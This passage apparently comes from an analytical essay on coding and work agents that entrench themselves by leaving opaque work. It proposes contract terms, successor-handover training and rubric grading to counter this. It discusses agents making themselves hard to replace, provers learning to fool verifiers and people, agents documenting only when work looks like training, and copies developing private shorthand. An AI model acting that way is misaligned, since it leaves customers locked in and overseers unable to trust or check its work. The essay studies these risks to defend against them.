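| Closed product, entrenching agent | 20 | 13 | Stays |
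| Portable product, tidy agent | 2 | 3 | Switches |
| Portable product, entrenching agent | 2 | 13 | Stays |

With the closed product, the firm renews whatever the agent does, so renewals don't differ between the two versions. With a portable product, the firm renews only if it has the entrenching agent. The firm is still better off than before, because it can now leave a tidy agent, but a vendor that compares the two versions by renewals would now keep the entrenching one.

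A contract term can affect an agent's habits only if it depends on something those habits change. A customer could meet that condition by withholding part of the payment until another agent has completed a sample of the work. Vought already requires agencies to hide the data for their independent tests from the vendor, and the same rule would make this trial hard to prepare for. But his memo covers testing whether the system is fit for purpose and doesn't mention testing a successor.

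If failed trials cost the vendor money, the vendor would have a reason to run similar trials before release, and the tidy version would then do better in selection. The vendor could also use the same trial in training to improve the results further, and being hard to replace would lower the agent's score there.

Under Vought's memo, federal contracts must permanently bar vendors from using an agency's nonpublic data, or outputs based on it, to train commercial models without the agency's consent. Without that consent, a vendor that fails an agency's handover trial would have to build its own practice tasks instead of training on the agency's data.

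A purchasing term can also cover how a model is trained. GSA's clause requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately. A similar term could require reasonable efforts to train agents to produce work that another agent can continue. It would be hard to enforce without a trial, since a buyer can't easily check what efforts the vendor made in training.

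Only some customers would have to test handovers for a vendor to care. Suppose the entrenching version raises renewals by 5 percentage points among customers who never test, and lowers them by 30 points among those who do. If all customers are worth the same, the tidy version brings more renewals once the share of customers who test, p, satisfies

30p > 5(1 − p)

which means more than one in seven. Customers who never ask for portability would then benefit too, provided the vendor gives everyone the same version.

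But the vendor might instead give the model an instruction to document every fix only when it works for customers who test, and leave the default alone. This would protect those customers without changing the model's weights, so the objection matters less for them. It wouldn't protect other customers, and their renewals would still favor the habit that makes the agent hard to replace.

A customer can also give the instruction directly, for example in AGENTS.md. Orlanski and colleagues found that such instructions made agents' code cleaner at first, but the code usually still deteriorated as the work went on. The invoice firm would therefore need to check from time to time, perhaps by giving another agent only the files and a few days' invoices to process. If the second agent got stuck, the firm could ask the incumbent for the missing reasons while it still had them.

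Whether the checks are worth paying for depends on when the firm decides to make them. In the two-year example, choosing the tidy agent over the entrenching one saved only 1 in total, because the entrenching agent's vendor gave a larger discount at the start. A firm that plans its checks before it signs should therefore spend less than 1 on them, if the vendor expects them and prices accordingly. A firm that has already received the larger discount could save up to 10 in the second year if its checks cut the replacement cost from 15 to 5.

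## Training that penalizes opaque work

Customers can influence an agent's habits only through its vendor, but a developer can change them directly by rewarding work that others can follow. Without such a reward, training may push the other way. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward that Cognition, a company that makes the coding agent Devin, used to train one of Devin's models:

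R = S − λC

S is 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. C is the cost of the run, and λ sets how much that cost matters at each effort level a user can choose. Of two successful runs at the same level, the cheaper one scores higher, so this reward discourages documentation that doesn't count toward success. Cognition designed the penalty to reflect what users pay, but the penalty leaves out what someone may later spend working out what the agent did.

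### Grading the documentation

A developer can counter this with a rubric, a list of written criteria that a grader applies to the files. The grader is usually another language model. For the invoice agent, the rubric might ask for the purpose of every script, the reason for every exception, and instructions that let a newcomer run the whole process. The reward becomes

R = S − λC + wD

where D is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. In the earlier example, documenting the scripts cost the agent 0.05 of reward in task 1. If documenting raises D from 0 to 1, it pays whenever w is above 0.05. The agent earns this reward within the same task, so the discount and the length of the chain no longer matter.

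Developers already train on similar criteria. The weighted reward in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* can include a term for following a style guide, and Cursor used written hints to improve Composer's coding style and communication. Both address how the work reads, but neither measures what a newcomer can do with it.

A grader may reward work that only looks clear, just as a complexity measure rewards a model for splitting code into artificially small functions. Suppose the invoice agent writes that one supplier can't be paid until the third of the month because of its payment terms, when the real reason is that the supplier's credit notes arrive on the second. A grader that reads only the files would probably accept this short, specific explanation, and a successor that believed it would start paying too early as soon as the terms changed.

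Longer documentation isn't necessarily better. A rubric that gives a point for each topic covered rewards the agent for writing something about every topic, but not for putting the most important facts first. A newcomer might get 200 pages about invoices and miss the line about the third of the month. Penalizing length would help, but it would also give the agent a reason to abbreviate.

Omissions are even harder to catch. If the incumbent learned about the credit notes from an email that it didn't save, the grader sees a tidy script with an odd date in it. The grader can penalize the omission only if it has another way to know that the date had a reason.

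### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A developer can test whether a grader can tell right work from wrong, instead of asking the grader whether the work looks clear. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school math problems, which have known answers. They found that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning harder to check.

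Their remedy is a game between provers, which write solutions, and a smaller model called a verifier, which judges them. Training repeats three steps:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

As training progressed, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking the helpful prover's solutions under time pressure also became more accurate, although its training had used only small verifiers. A weak model can therefore partly substitute for a human reader.

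But people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Learning to fool a small model had also made the prover better at fooling people. An agent trained against a documentation grader could similarly learn to write convincing explanations that are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues could identify the wrong solutions because they knew the answers, but there may be no record of the true reasons behind a year of invoice scripts.

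Work can also be easy to check but hard to continue. A newcomer may be able to confirm that a script matched last month's invoices correctly and still not know how to change it when two suppliers merge. Memory-R2 and CODESKILL, the 2026 methods in which a frozen model has to use another model's notes, come closer to testing whether someone else can continue the work. Both are research methods, but Cognition does something related in commercial training by using earlier versions of SWE-2 to make its verifiers stricter. Stricter verifiers reject more bad work, but they don't make good work easier to follow unless they also test for that.

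### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark that tests whether a software project's maintainers would merge an agent's change. Maintainers are responsible for the project and have to keep working with any code they accept. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

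A change that fails any blocker criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. Tests check whether the code works, while a language model judges qualities such as readability. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author pretends to be a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to get a passing score with bad work, much as the sneaky prover does.

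One task shows how such criteria can protect future maintainers. The agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the rest directly to the error stream, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sent warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination.

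But readability is not a blocker. If it made up a tenth of the score, an unreadable change that met every other criterion would still score 90%. An agent trained on this score would gain more from passing one extra blocker than from making all its code readable.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria than the original version. It also tests more for problems that the agent should notice without being told, such as a second copy of the bug it has to fix. Models score much lower on it than on version 1.1, which came between the two:

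| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0. Even the best models therefore get less than half the available score. The shortfall doesn't measure opacity alone, because the new tasks are also larger, with model solutions that change 89% more lines on average, and an agent scores zero if its code doesn't work.

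FrontierCode is an evaluation with private tasks, but Cognition lets other developers have their models tested on it, so a developer could use the scores to select which version to release. Building 10,000 training tasks to the same standard, at 40 hours each, would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 people working full time for a year.

The benchmark also stops too early to measure how hard the agent would be to replace. Each task gives the agent one issue in one repository, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A maintainer who accepts the result is predicting that others will be able to work with it, but nobody then tries to do so. The maintainers also know their projects well enough to say what a good change must include, whereas a finance manager may know much less about the invoice scripts than the agent does.

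### Written rules on reliance and openness

Some developers also write down how their models should behave and train the models on that text. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from Claude. Under the January 2026 version, Claude shouldn't try to maximize engagement or reliance. People may rely on it for things like code they can't write themselves, as long as they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Claude should also keep its work legible to people and, because it works so fast, may need to take active steps to let them oversee it.

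On reflection, a firm would hardly endorse having to rely on an agent because the agent never explained its scripts. The principle therefore covers self-entrenchment well, but to apply it, the model must recognize that leaving out an explanation creates reliance.

Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude produces much of the training material, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Rankings are especially useful for reinforcement learning because a developer can turn them into a reward. If Claude ranks a documented script above an undocumented one, the next model can learn to write documented scripts. The constitution then works like a very broad rubric and has some of the same weaknesses, since comparing two scripts doesn't reveal the reasons that both left out.

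OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on October 29, 2026, with human agency as one of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An agent that makes a firm unable to choose a rival would seem to violate that value.

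The new version also has a section on human oversight. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), models must support correction and shutdown and make their actions legible. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) adds that they should report mistakes and risks. This should help anyone inspecting an agent's work in progress. But a successor also needs the reasons for decisions made months earlier, and an agent could explain those clearly to a supervisor at the time without ever recording them in the files.

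OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also discouraged models from fostering emotional reliance. Such rules fit chatbots better than work agents, because a firm can be locked in to an invoice agent that runs overnight even if nobody has opened it in weeks.

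Users can also weaken these rules. Mowshowitz notes that the October update made controlling and reporting side effects a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. A clerk in a hurry could tell the agent not to report its changes, even though the clerk's manager would have to deal with replacing the agent. The Spec also covers only the model, not product features such as memory, so a model could follow every rule while the vendor prevented customers from exporting what it remembered.

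OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests whether they do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) describes one of the test suites, which covers many of the Spec's statements with a small number of scenarios. OpenAI says its production models still don't fully reflect the Spec, because training can lag behind changes to the text, can't cover every situation, and sometimes teaches the opposite of what the Spec says. A cost penalty that taught an agent to skip documenting its work would be an example of the last problem.

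OpenAI adds that a model can produce the right output in training for the wrong reason, then behave differently elsewhere. More generally, penalizing visible signs of bad intent can teach a model to hide the intent instead of giving it up.

### Letting a successor finish the job

Honest and readable work can still be hard to take over. Suppose the invoice agent has agreed on a file format with each of 200 suppliers and has documented every format. A successor could read the list in minutes but might then have to persuade all 200 suppliers to accept files from a new sender. A grader that reads only the documentation would miss this extra work.

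The most direct remedy is to have a successor finish the job in training and credit its success to the first agent. The developer could start with a chain of three tasks in a lasting workspace. Before each later task, a coin toss decides whether the first agent continues or a successor takes over. The successor gets the files and notes, but not the first agent's context or private memory. The first agent's return is

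G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃

where R₂ and R₃ count in full even if a successor earned them.

In the earlier documentation example, clear notes cost 0.05 in task 1 and then brought the same agent 0.03 per task, while a successor would have gained 0.3. With a 50% chance of a successor, the expected gain per later task is

0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.165

At a discount of 0.6, the two later tasks together are worth

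0.6 × 0.165 + 0.36 × 0.165 = 0.158

which is more than three times the cost. A much smaller chance would also be enough:

| Chance of a successor on each later task | Expected gain per task | Discounted total | Total minus the cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.030 | 0.029 | −0.021 |
| 10% | 0.057 | 0.055 | +0.005 |
| 50% | 0.165 | 0.158 | +0.108 |

Writing notes increases an agent's expected reward only if its chance of being replaced on a task is above about 8%. An agent that is replaced on one task in ten during training therefore learns to write them, while an agent that is never replaced learns to skip them.

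The first agent must be credited for its successor's results. If those results counted only for the successor, as in context swapping, the first agent would have even less reason to write notes. It also matters that a coin toss decides the replacement, because if a simulated client chose when to dismiss the agent, the agent could score more by making itself hard to dismiss. The agent can't influence a coin, and it loses nothing by being replaced as long as the successor does well. In the formula for self-entrenchment, d is zero, and anything that hinders the successor lowers the first agent's own return.

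The score should include the successor's effort as well as its success. In KC and Budathoki's handoff experiments, losing the history mostly added work for the successor, so a reward for success alone would miss most of the harm. Cognition's formula could account for that work if C also included the successor's effort.

Counting that effort also helps prevent the first agent from leaving difficult work for someone else. Discounting can undermine this. With a discount factor of 0.6, work that would count 0.10 against the agent today counts only 0.06 against it if a successor does the work in the next task. If a successor takes over in the middle of a task, the developer should therefore count both agents' effort without a discount.

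The tasks also have to depend on what the first agent learned. For example, an email in task 1 could explain when the supplier's credit notes arrive. The developer would remove the email before task 2 and include an invoice from that supplier in task 3. If the first agent had left out the reason, the successor would probably pay too early and fail. Neither the developer nor a grader would have to spot the omission in the files. The same approach could cover the 200 suppliers if the simulation required a successor to deal with them.

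Frequent takeovers can make agents document too much. Suppose writing the notes lowers the reward by 0.15 instead of 0.05. With a 50% chance of a successor, the notes would still raise the total reward in training, since they add 0.158. But if real customers replaced the agent on only 10% of later tasks, the notes would add 0.057 per task for them, or 0.114 over two tasks, which is less than the 0.15 lost by writing them. Developers should therefore consider real jobs, which may last for far more than three tasks, when they set the chance of a takeover.

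An agent may also learn to document its work only when the work looks like a training exercise. Keeping the timing of handovers secret doesn't solve this problem, though it does prevent the agent from leaving its notes until just before a handover. A developer would also need to test handovers on deployed agents' work, with the customers' permission.

### Who should take over

Replacing the first agent with one successor adds no tasks to the chain, but the successor needs time to get to know the work, and developers have to run several models. A single takeover is also a noisy measure, because a successor may fail with excellent files or succeed with terrible ones. Using four successors would reduce the noise, but if each tried both later tasks, a three-task chain would require nine task runs. Doing this in a tenth of the chains would raise the average from 3 runs per chain to 3.6, or by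 20%.

The cheapest successor is another copy of the same model, but copies can develop private conventions. If training updates the same weights on both agents' work, it can reinforce both writing in shorthand and reading it. None of the coding handoff studies found evidence that current models do this, although none of those models had trained with successors. Using an earlier copy with fixed weights as the successor would stop the two from developing new conventions together, but that copy would still share many of the first agent's habits. For example, if both always check for duplicate payments, the copy will succeed even if the notes never mention that check.

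A small change to the example shows why the mix of successors matters. Suppose plain notes still cost 0.05, while shorthand costs only 0.02 and is just as useful to copies of the model but useless to anyone else. With a 50% chance of a successor and a discount of 0.6, the net gains are:

| Successors | Plain notes | Shorthand |
|---|---|---|
| All are copies | +0.108 | +0.138 |
| Half are copies | +0.108 | +0.066 |
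| None are copies | +0.108 | −0.006 |

When an agent's only successors are copies of itself, training favors the shorthand, even though the shorthand makes the agent harder to replace with anything else. Plain notes do better once more than about 21% of successors are other models or people.

Those other successors should also vary, because an agent that always handed over to the same model could learn to leave out whatever that model already knew. Training with weaker successors would penalize explanations that only a very capable reader could follow, though including too many would encourage agents to explain the obvious. Successors could also start with different tools, since notes that only make sense inside the vendor's product are of little use to a customer who is leaving it.

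People are the most important successors to include and the hardest to use in large numbers. If people took over one in every 1,000 chains in a training run of 500,000, and spent an hour on each, the developer would need 500 hours of their time. A developer could pay for that, but 500 results are too few to shape much of the agent's behavior directly. The developer could instead use them to check whether the model successors struggle with the same files as people, and change the mix of successors if they don't. Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest that small models can be useful substitutes for people, but those results are for math solutions, which take minutes to check. A person taking over a year of invoice work might need days just to find out what was missing.

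A vendor has little commercial reason to include its competitors' models in this training, but it could use open models, like the three in KC and Budathoki's experiments, as outside successors without a competitor's cooperation. Customers could check whether the training had worked by running their own handover trials with another vendor's agent.
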